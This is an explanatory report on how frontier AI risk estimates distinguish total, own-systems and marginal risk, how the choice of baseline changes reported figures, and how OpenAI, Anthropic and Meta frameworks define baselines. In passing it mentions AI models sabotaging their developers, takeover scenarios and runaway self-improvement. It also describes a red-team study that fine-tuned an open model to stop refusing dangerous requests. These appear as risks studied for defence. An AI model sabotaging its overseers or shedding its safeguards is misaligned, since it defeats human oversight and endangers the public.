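# Absolute and marginal risk in frontier AI risk estimates

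## The quantities a risk estimate can report

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them publish assessments of whether the models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging the organisation that runs them. Many companies also have a safety framework, a published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting such risks. An assessment typically ends in a short verdict, usually that the risk is low.

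When a risk estimate is "low", readers often cannot tell whether that describes a level or a difference. The level is how likely a catastrophe is once people are using the model. The difference is how much likelier the model makes a catastrophe than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published statements of both kinds. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its own models, it put the level of risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic opens the summary of the catastrophic-risk tests with a comparison, concluding that the new model does not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. This may reassure readers, but only those who already know how dangerous the most capable model is.

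### Levels and differences

A probability of catastrophe is meaningful only if the reader knows which events count as catastrophes. Safety engineers define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). An estimate of catastrophic risk fixes the severity in advance by specifying a class of events, which leaves only the probability to estimate. Developers and governments choose different classes. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses "catastrophic risk" to refer to harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, uses a lower threshold. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes severe harm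 to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and cites a British government register in which more than 1,000 deaths make an event catastrophic. A 1% yearly chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 people is a very different finding from a 1% yearly chance of global collapse.

Total risk is the probability of a catastrophe from all the sources counted, in a stated period, given that the developer deploys the model. With a vertical bar for "given", that is:

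P(catastrophe | deployed)

The figure reflects the developer's safeguards as they currently exist. Safeguards are measures to prevent people from using a model to cause harm, such as filters that block dangerous requests or security that keeps thieves from copying the model.

Marginal risk needs a second probability, the one for the baseline. The baseline is the situation without the model, against which the analyst compares the risk. It might be the world as it was in 2023 or today's world with every rival's model in it, and the choice can change the answer a great deal. Marginal risk is the first probability minus the second:

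P(catastrophe | deployed) − P(catastrophe | baseline)

The two probabilities in a marginal risk estimate have to cover the same events over the same period, or the difference between them will include changes unrelated to the model. Only one of the two situations being compared can occur, so at least one of the probabilities always describes a situation that nobody can observe.

Own-systems risk is the probability of a catastrophe to which one developer's systems contribute, with that developer's safeguards in place and without subtracting anything for what others do. It is smaller than total risk whenever some catastrophes could happen without those systems contributing. It can be larger than marginal risk because a model may contribute to a catastrophe that would have happened anyway.

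These quantities can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1.0% in the baseline and 1.2% once a developer deploys its model. Over 10,000 years, catastrophes would occur in 100 years without the model and 120 with it. Suppose also that the attackers used this developer's model in 50 of the 120, and that in 30 of those 50 they would have succeeded with another tool. Those 30 count towards own-systems risk but not marginal risk.

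| Quantity | Value | What the developer could truthfully write |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 1.2% a year | "The chance of a catastrophe this year is 1.2%." |
| Own-systems risk | 0.5% a year | "The chance of a catastrophe involving our model is 0.5%." |
| Marginal risk | 0.2 percentage points a year | "Our model adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk." |
| Relative increase | 20% | "Our model makes a catastrophe a fifth more likely." |

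Each sentence is misleading on its own. Readers may blame the model for the whole 1.2%, although five sixths of that risk existed before it. The 0.2 percentage points seem negligible, but if the catastrophe would kill a hundred million people, they amount to 200,000 expected deaths a year. The 20% sounds alarming, but it would be the same if the model had raised the risk from 0.0010% to 0.0012%. Any two of the total, the marginal risk and the relative increase are enough to calculate the third and the baseline, but one alone is not. Own-systems risk can't be calculated from the other figures, because it depends on which tools the attackers used and what they would have done without them.

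Marginal risk can also be negative. If defenders use a model to find and fix more weaknesses than attackers exploit with it, a catastrophe is less likely than in the baseline. Own-systems risk cannot fall below zero, and it does not account for disasters that the developer's model prevented.

Uplift, which readers easily mistake for marginal risk, is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the tools available in the baseline. A researcher can measure it by giving the model to one group of volunteers and only a search engine to another, then comparing how well the groups do. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from uplift also requires other estimates, such as how many people would attempt the task and how many of them would fail at a later step where the model doesn't help. A model that provides large uplift may therefore add very little risk if almost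 nobody attempts the task.

"Absolute risk" causes the most confusion of these terms because authors use it for several different levels of risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in London, uses it for the total amount of risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses it in one passage for the risk that remains after the company's own safeguards (own-systems risk), and in another for the level of risk that systems like its own impose across the industry. From the phrase alone, a reader can tell only that the author has not subtracted a baseline.

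### How "marginal risk" entered AI policy

The term "marginal risk" came into AI policy through a dispute over open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot take the weights back, and users can remove the safeguards. By late 2023, a US executive order had called for a report to the president on these models, and the European Union was deciding how far to exempt them from its AI Act. Several research groups had also reported that open models could provide information relevant to biological weapons.

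In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) objected that this evidence lacked a comparison. They pointed out that the same information was on Wikipedia and in publications of the US National Academies, and that an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. They argued that policy should depend on how much open models added to the risk relative to closed models, or to older technology such as search engines, and found the evidence on that point "quite limited". They also argued that several proposed rules would burden open developers most, so from the beginning the concept of marginal risk served to put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions.

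Two months later, an enlarged group turned the objection into a six-step method for analysing a given kind of misuse, published in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how the attack would run. The second and third steps are to assess the risk that exists without open models and the current defences against it, from spam filters to criminal law. Fourth, the analyst asks for evidence that open models add to that risk. Fifth, the analyst considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and sixth, sets out the uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis.

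The group checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. The group cautioned that an incomplete study might still be sound, but it could not by itself show that open models had increased the risk to society.

Kapoor and colleagues analysed two risks of open models and reached opposite conclusions about marginal risk. They judged it low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the same models to patch their systems, and the group knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. This judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of people made without their consent, because people without technical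 skill could now use open models adapted to depict a particular person. They reached this conclusion even though the existing problem was already large, with a single bot on the messaging service Telegram having produced more than 100,000 such images of women using older techniques.

The group listed limits that later users of the term have not always repeated. The six steps cover only known dangers, and they do not weigh risks against benefits, so they cannot settle whether to release a model. The group also set aside AI takeover scenarios, which are among the catastrophes that developers now assess. The method does not produce a probability, but it does require an account of existing risk. Anyone who completed all six steps with numbers would therefore have both the baseline risk and the added risk, and could also publish the total.

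The idea spread quickly among people working on open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, lists the six steps. A version of the Stanford brief, *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (2024), appeared in *Science* in October 2024.

In a brief tracing the idea's spread, Williams and colleagues found that it reached the safety frameworks of companies that keep their model weights private in 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks with language of this kind in February, and OpenAI added a section titled "marginal risk" in April. Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in response to a rival's conduct only in an "extreme emergency", but it adopted a broader provision in October 2024. According to the brief, at least six of the thirteen organisations with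 a safety framework referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models by October 2025. Including Microsoft and Amazon is partly a matter of interpretation, because their frameworks refer to available tools in general, which may or may not include a rival's closed model.

Kapoor and colleagues used marginal risk to assess how much releasing a model's weights adds to existing risk, which bore on whether governments should restrict such releases. Closed-model developers now use it to assess how much risk their own model adds when other companies' models are already available. The result can affect how strong a developer's safeguards need to be and can determine whether it examines a danger at all. The Frontier Model Forum lists "heightened marginal risk" first among the features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework.

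### Verdicts in words

Percentages make the distinction easy to see, but developers seldom publish any. Nuclear engineers can start from past component failure rates. AI developers have no such record, and the Frontier Model Forum describes their risk estimates as mostly qualitative, with the few numbers often based on expert opinion. The criteria developers use to judge risk are also verbal. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the reviewers observed that Anthropic's tests for adequate safeguards contain no numerical thresholds.

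Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its Risk Reports, periodic public assessments of the catastrophic risks of its models and activities, "quantify risk". The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates four threats in words. The ratings are "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI models and for the production of known chemical or biological weapons, "very low" for automated research, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. Anthropic explains in the introduction that it considers both the marginal risk and the level that would result if all developers had similar models and practices, but the summary table has only one phrase per threat.

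Outside reviewers have had to use the same terms. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". In a separate review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk estimate for automated research. These are useful judgements about the quality of an argument, but they don't specify a quantity, and two experts who accept the same phrase could have in mind probabilities that differ a hundredfold.

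The distinction between the level of risk and the difference a model makes also applies to estimates given in words. The developer in the invented example could honestly call the 1.2% level "low" and the 0.2 percentage point difference "very low". If the same model were in a far more dangerous world, where it raised the yearly risk from 30.0% to 30.2%, "very low" would be just as accurate a description of the difference.

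A verbal risk rating can also change for reasons unrelated to absolute or marginal risk. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's individual claims still supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. The change was therefore not a measurement of growing danger.

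A developer could remove much of this ambiguity without having any reliable numbers. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes a sample risk limit: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not increase by more than a given number of percentage points. Although the paper leaves both amounts unspecified, the sample identifies the attackers and the kind of harm, and the word "increase" shows that the limit applies to a difference. It does not specify the baseline from which the increase is measured.

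## How the choice of baseline changes the reported number

Developers and researchers have compared AI models with at least seven baselines: a person with no tools, a person with internet search, the AI available in a fixed past year, existing open-weight models, the best competing model, the developer's own previous model, and human experts. The same model can look dangerous compared with one baseline and almost harmless compared with another.

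### An invented example

Suppose a novice tries to make a weapon that would cause a catastrophe. The novice's chance of success is 0.1% without any tools, 1% with internet search, 3% with the best open-weight model, 4% with a rival's closed model and 5% with a developer's new model. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that exactly one novice tries each year, always with the best tool available, and that nobody else could cause such a catastrophe. The yearly probability of a catastrophe then equals the novice's chance of success, and the new model's marginal risk is 5% minus the chance of success under the chosen baseline.

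| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model | Ratio of new risk to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.1% | 4.9 percentage points | 50 |
| Internet search | 1% | 4 percentage points | 5 |
| Best open-weight model | 3% | 2 percentage points | 1.7 |
| Rival's model | 4% | 1 percentage point | 1.25 |

The model and the novice are the same in every row, and total risk after deployment is always 5% a year. The developer could still truthfully report an increase of anywhere from 1 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

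The ratios vary even more, and when the baseline is close to zero, a small change in it can change the ratio greatly. If the unaided novice's chance were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the difference would only rise from 4.9 to 4.99 percentage points, but the ratio would rise from 50 to 500. An ordinary experiment with 100 unaided volunteers could not show which baseline was right, because probably none of them would succeed in either case. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends stating increases as differences, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

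Inconsistent baselines can also reverse the ranking of two models. Developer A makes the new model in the table, compares it with the rival's model and reports an increase of 1 percentage point. Developer B has a weaker model that gives the novice a 3.5% chance, compares it with internet search and reports an increase of 2.5 points. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that B's model is more dangerous. If both developers had used internet search as the baseline, A would have reported 4 points and B 2.5.

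If B had used the rival's model as the baseline, the subtraction would have given −0.5 points. The marginal risk of B's model would be about zero rather than negative, because a well-informed attacker would keep using the rival's model.

### What each baseline can show

When the baseline is people working without any tools, the difference shows how much a model adds to what they already know. This baseline is seldom realistic, because an attacker without the model would still have a search engine. The difference therefore includes help the attacker could have found online or in a library.

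Researchers who run trials with volunteers usually give the control group internet search. The result shows what AI adds to older technology, which matters to a government that wants to know whether AI has changed the threat. It doesn't show what would happen if one developer withheld a model, since attackers could use a different one.

Existing open-weight models are a better baseline for that decision. Nobody can withdraw them, so attackers will have them whatever the developer does. But attackers differ in which models they can run. Williams and colleagues point out that moving from a closed model to an open one can be costly, and that some attackers may not know which model would help them most. The best open model is not what those attackers would realistically use instead.

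Comparing a new model with the best competing model, open or closed, gives the most direct estimate of how much risk its release adds to the current level. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes using the closed frontier to decide how much testing an open release needs, with the most intensive tests for a model that exceeds it and lighter ones for a model well below it. The same paper notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and models. One reason may be that a developer can't examine a rival's model properly. According to Williams and colleagues, published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests, and companies keep some safeguards confidential. The rival can also strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model at any time.

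A developer can avoid these difficulties by using its own previous model as the baseline, because it can run the same tests on both models. This comparison shows what has changed since the last release, but not whether the last release was acceptable. If the previous model in the example gave the novice a 4.8% chance, the new one adds only 0.2 percentage points.

Some comparisons use human experts as the baseline. A score above theirs suggests that a model has a skill that used to be scarce, but most attackers would not use an expert if the model did not exist, so the difference between model and expert is not a marginal risk in the sense defined earlier. Comparison with humans makes more sense when AI replaces people. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for organisations that want to automate existing work, considers an AI system that would replace one of two human reviewers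 of applications. The human process is then the real alternative, although *MARIA* acknowledges that organisations rarely measure the risks of their human processes and tend to accept them because nothing has gone badly wrong.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much a model's margin on a single test can depend on whether the baseline is experts or other open models. Beam, an open-weight model, answered 61% of the questions correctly on a test of knowledge about laboratory work with human pathogens. That was 30 percentage points above a reference score of 31%, which is higher than the median score of expert biologists on questions in their own fields. It was only 0.3 points above the score of the next-best open model.

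Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the difference from each declared baseline, such as people alone, the previous system and no system. AI developers who already have the test results could add these comparisons with little extra work.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline contains no modern AI systems, such as a world with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. In the invented example, the new model adds 4 points to a pre-AI baseline of internet search and 1 point to a post-AI baseline that includes the rival's model.

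Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that companies did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues also found a mixture of baselines, including comparisons with human performance. A reported difference is very hard to interpret when the baseline is not specified. An increase of "1 percentage point" could describe a model that gives a novice a 1.1% chance of success, if the baseline is no tools, or a 5% chance, if the baseline is a rival's model.

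Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, be more transparent about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation addresses their main concern about post-AI baselines, that each model can appear safe while the combined risk keeps growing.

The label "post-AI" does not fully specify a baseline, because the best available model can change within weeks. Two developers who both use post-AI baselines, one in March and one in September, may be comparing their models with very different ones. Readers also need the date and the name of the comparison model. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* raises the questions of whether a developer should include its own existing models in the baseline or only its competitors', and whether it should include models that it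 expects competitors to release. Including expected models could lead every company to behave recklessly, partly because each assumes that the others will.

### Fixing the baseline year

A developer can keep the baseline constant by tying it to a particular year. Anthropic used 2023 when it first assessed a model's risk without safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey. The Forum considers consistency the main advantage of a fixed year, but objects that developers who hold to the old standard may fall behind less careful rivals, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

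The strength of the second objection depends on what the developer holds fixed. If the baseline is the whole world of 2023, and laboratory equipment has since become cheaper, the comparison will count the effect of cheaper equipment as risk from AI. The developer can avoid this by using today's world and holding only the AI at its 2023 level. Even then, sources differ on which AI a 2023 baseline includes. Alaga and Chen offer 2023 as an example of a world without modern AI, while Williams and colleagues describe a baseline in which people can use the models available in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, so the two readings could produce different numbers.

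Pre-AI conditions are also becoming harder to recreate as companies build AI into ordinary tools. The control group in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was meant to have the internet but no AI. By the summer of 2025, that meant blocking AI-written summaries in search engines as well as chatbot websites, both on participants' devices and on the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the group later reported occasionally using AI tools for the study, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

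A firewall will remove less of AI's influence from future control groups, because their members will have learned with AI for years and many of the web pages they consult will contain text that AI wrote. Researchers can still run an open-weight model from 2023, but they can't restore the internet of 2023 or a closed model that its developer has retired. They could compare new volunteers with the results of an old control group, but the volunteers might differ from that group in other ways, including how much they already know about AI.

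### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether AI models' high test scores translate into practical help. One of the study's organisers recalled in a note for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether such a model would enable a novice to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

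The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus. The control group could use search engines, YouTube, Wikipedia, scientific databases and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The 77 people in the AI group had the same resources and could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Access to these models was the only intended difference between the groups.

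Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference of −1.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances, but a modest benefit is most likely.

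The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the control group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill at using them will both improve. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, another version of the organiser's note published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. It proposes running them about every six months, because studies of this length don't fit companies' release schedules.

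Hong and colleagues measured the uplift that mid-2025 models gave novices over internet search. Their design could not show how much any one model added to the others, because people in the AI group could switch between them.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI used a different comparison when it prepared to release its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further to stop it refusing dangerous requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

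In biology, the team compared the modified model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might obtain by getting around its safeguards. Where they could, they also included scores from human experts. In hacking, o3 was the only comparison model.

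The modified model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by only a single point on that one. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by small margins. It was worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3 in hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without substantially advancing the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

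The team gave the extra training only to OpenAI's model, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the other open models and probably overstated the difference between those models and OpenAI's. The baseline also changed during the study. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran additional biology tests, finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were released, so its results covered neither.

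These results are differences in capability, as measured by test scores. They do not measure uplift, because no volunteers used the models. There is also no known way to convert a gap of a few points into a probability of catastrophe. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to make a final determination of the risk.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether attackers could train the model to reach "High" capability, a fixed level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI concluded that they could not. The second is whether the release would significantly advance biological capabilities beyond those of existing open models. Wallace and colleagues argue that developers of open models should consider both marginal risk and "absolute" risk, meaning the level of dangerous capability that open models have reached. Otherwise,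 a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps.

### Later trials

Amazon has since run a much larger study, which covered planning but not laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) analysed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans from 527 non-experts. One group planned with an unreleased model, another used a traditional search engine, and a third started with the search engine and revised their plans with the model a day later. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI.

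The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when the team retested it.

The chemical results show how much the choice of baseline matters. Experts judged 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones to contain instruction at or above expert level, but the model provided material uplift over internet search in only one of the two areas. Gupta and colleagues also found that, in at least one area, the model had significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans, so whether people already have a plan is also part of the baseline.

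Reflection AI used existing open models as the baseline in its 2026 trial. Ten novices used Beam to plan a dangerous biological project on paper, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The mean scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's points, and the median was zero in both groups. Based on this trial and other tests, Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning no material change relative to comparable open-weight models.

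The company also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Its trial had no group with internet search alone, so it could not measure uplift over search directly. But a low average score still limits how large the uplift could be. If scores can't fall below zero, the people who used Beam can't have gained more than 0.4 points on average over any baseline. Each group had only ten people, so this is weak evidence about novices in general. An average can also hide the rare person who succeeds, and one person in the Kimi group did score high.

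These studies measure different things, so their results should not be treated as equivalent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against direct comparisons between uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes large uplift in access to information, but low and uncertain uplift across the whole process of making a biological weapon.

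### From uplift to the probability of a catastrophe

The invented example turned uplift into marginal risk by assuming one attempt a year and no further obstacles. More realistic assumptions can make the marginal risk much smaller. Suppose that novices make one serious attempt every 20 years and that only one in ten of those who complete the task in a trial would get through the remaining steps. An uplift of 4 percentage points over internet search then adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, or one extra catastrophe in 5,000 years. With ten attempts a year, the same trial result would give a figure about 200 times higher. Both assumptions may also depend on the model, which could encourage more people to try or help with the later steps.

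A fivefold uplift doesn't necessarily mean a fivefold risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The numbers would fit if novices accounted for a quarter of the existing risk and everything else stayed the same, because a fivefold increase in that quarter would double the total. The forecast is a judgement about a result that nobody has observed.

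Trials with novices also leave out the most capable attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that states and similarly well-equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already so capable, but that even modest improvements could matter more for these groups. If AI raised an expert team's chance of success from 40% to 44%, the ratio would be only 1.1, but the difference would be 4 percentage points, the same as for the novice whose chance rose from 1% to 5%.

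## Baselines named in company safety frameworks and in law

Most companies build their safety frameworks around capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, defines these as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risks and require new safeguards. Some thresholds include a baseline, such as the help a novice could get from older tools. Others specify only an ability, so whether a model reaches them doesn't depend on what other models can do.

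A company may then use a second baseline to decide how strong its safeguards need to be. The same framework can therefore compare a model with technology from several years ago in one place and with a rival's latest model in another.

### OpenAI: the tools of 2021

The main baseline in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) is the technology of 2021. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. The company was still applying the framework's thresholds in September.

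OpenAI tracks a danger as a main category only if it meets five criteria. One is that the danger is "net new", meaning that the harm could not happen at the same scale, at the same cost or by the hand of the same kind of attacker with existing tools but no frontier AI. OpenAI gives tools available as of 2021 as an example of existing tools.

OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons also uses 2021 as its baseline. A model reaches "High" capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known weapons, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The threshold is therefore defined by a difference, the uplift a model provides. OpenAI also describes the resulting danger as a difference, a significantly increased likelihood and frequency of attacks, but gives no number for "meaningful" or "significantly".

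The 2021 baseline includes some modern AI, since developers could already use OpenAI's GPT-3 that year. This probably matters little because GPT-3 was so much weaker than current models. A novice in 2026 can also buy equipment and read papers that did not exist in 2021, and OpenAI does not say whether these count as tools that the comparison should exclude.

OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds for weapons and hacking name no baseline year. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. A rival's model with the same ability would not change the classification. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, designated Astra the company's first Critical model under the hacking threshold.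 The designation describes a level of capability, not the probability of catastrophe or how much danger Astra adds.

OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline for AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One of the two tests for Critical is that the model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took about twenty weeks in 2024. These baselines are easier to check than the one for weapons because OpenAI has records of its own work in 2024, while nobody has a record of how novices with the tools of 2021 would have fared at making a weapon.

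Once a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers both the absolute level of risk that would remain after safeguards and "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. The second of these is a post-AI baseline, and considering it is part of the ordinary procedure. A model can therefore cross a threshold by comparison with 2021, after which the committee takes today's rival models into account when assessing its safeguards. The framework does not specify how much weight the committee should give those models.

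### Anthropic: the best AI of 2023

Anthropic uses a later year for a different threat, novel chemical and biological weapons. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 has a threshold for these weapons that the company had revised in May. Anthropic asks its assessors to imagine a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and people who recently earned doctorates at leading universities. The team wants to make a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Without the model, it would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps several hundred. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to design and deploy the weapon without that specialist.

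A footnote defines "without the model" as "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". This limits only the AI to 2023, so the team presumably has today's laboratories and publications. The comparison combines two baselines from the previous section, human experts and past AI. Without the model, the team would need the specialist, so comparing the model with the specialist measures how much the model helps the team.

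For the same task and attacker, a new model should appear to provide more uplift over OpenAI's 2021 baseline than over Anthropic's 2023 baseline, because the best models of 2023 included GPT-4, which was not available in 2021. But OpenAI's threshold concerns novices and known weapons, while Anthropic's concerns a well-funded team and new weapons, so the years alone do not show which company is stricter.

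Anthropic's own threshold for known weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, but has no stated baseline. For models above this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model. This standard concerns an increase in risk, but Anthropic does not say what the increase is measured from. The developer has to show that its safeguards work if attackers would otherwise have only a search engine, but if they would otherwise have a rival's unprotected model, it could argue that even weak safeguards leave them no more dangerous.

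The recommendation for AI systems that might act against their developers is clearer. The developer should argue that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The implied baseline is the same world without the sabotage. Rivals' models hardly matter to this comparison, because it concerns how one developer's systems change the likelihood of a catastrophe.

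### A baseline for the pace of research

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research. Models can cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has to be measured against a baseline rate. The first wording, from February 2026, described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic reported that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress. It clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

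The July version requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two successive ninefold gains, or 81-fold in total.

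The July revision also addressed cases where other factors slow progress. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be with the same shortage and no AI tools, but no faster than it was before. Anthropic decided that this case would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown might continue to offset AI's contribution. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, so it requires the observed or expected pace to rise and does not count a large marginal contribution by itself.

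This is the most precisely specified baseline in the policy. It includes a numerical speed, but the policy does not convert that speed into a probability of catastrophe.

### Comparisons with whatever else is available

Other companies have compared their models with an unspecified range of available alternatives. Williams and colleagues collected the companies' wording as of October 2025. Meta's February 2025 framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if the scenario would not happen without "this particular model".

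Meta's test sets a very demanding standard for how much difference a model must make. In the invented example from the first section, only 20 of the 50 attacks that used the developer's model would count under the test, because the other 30 would have succeeded without the model. If the test is read literally, a model that could help kill thousands would not be critical if another available model could help just as well. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

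OpenAI acknowledges Meta's framework as one influence on its five criteria for choosing dangers. Its "net new" criterion resembles Meta's test, but OpenAI compares against a world without any frontier AI, whereas Meta compares against a world without one particular model. A danger that every leading model creates equally can therefore meet OpenAI's criterion but not Meta's, because none of those models would uniquely enable it.

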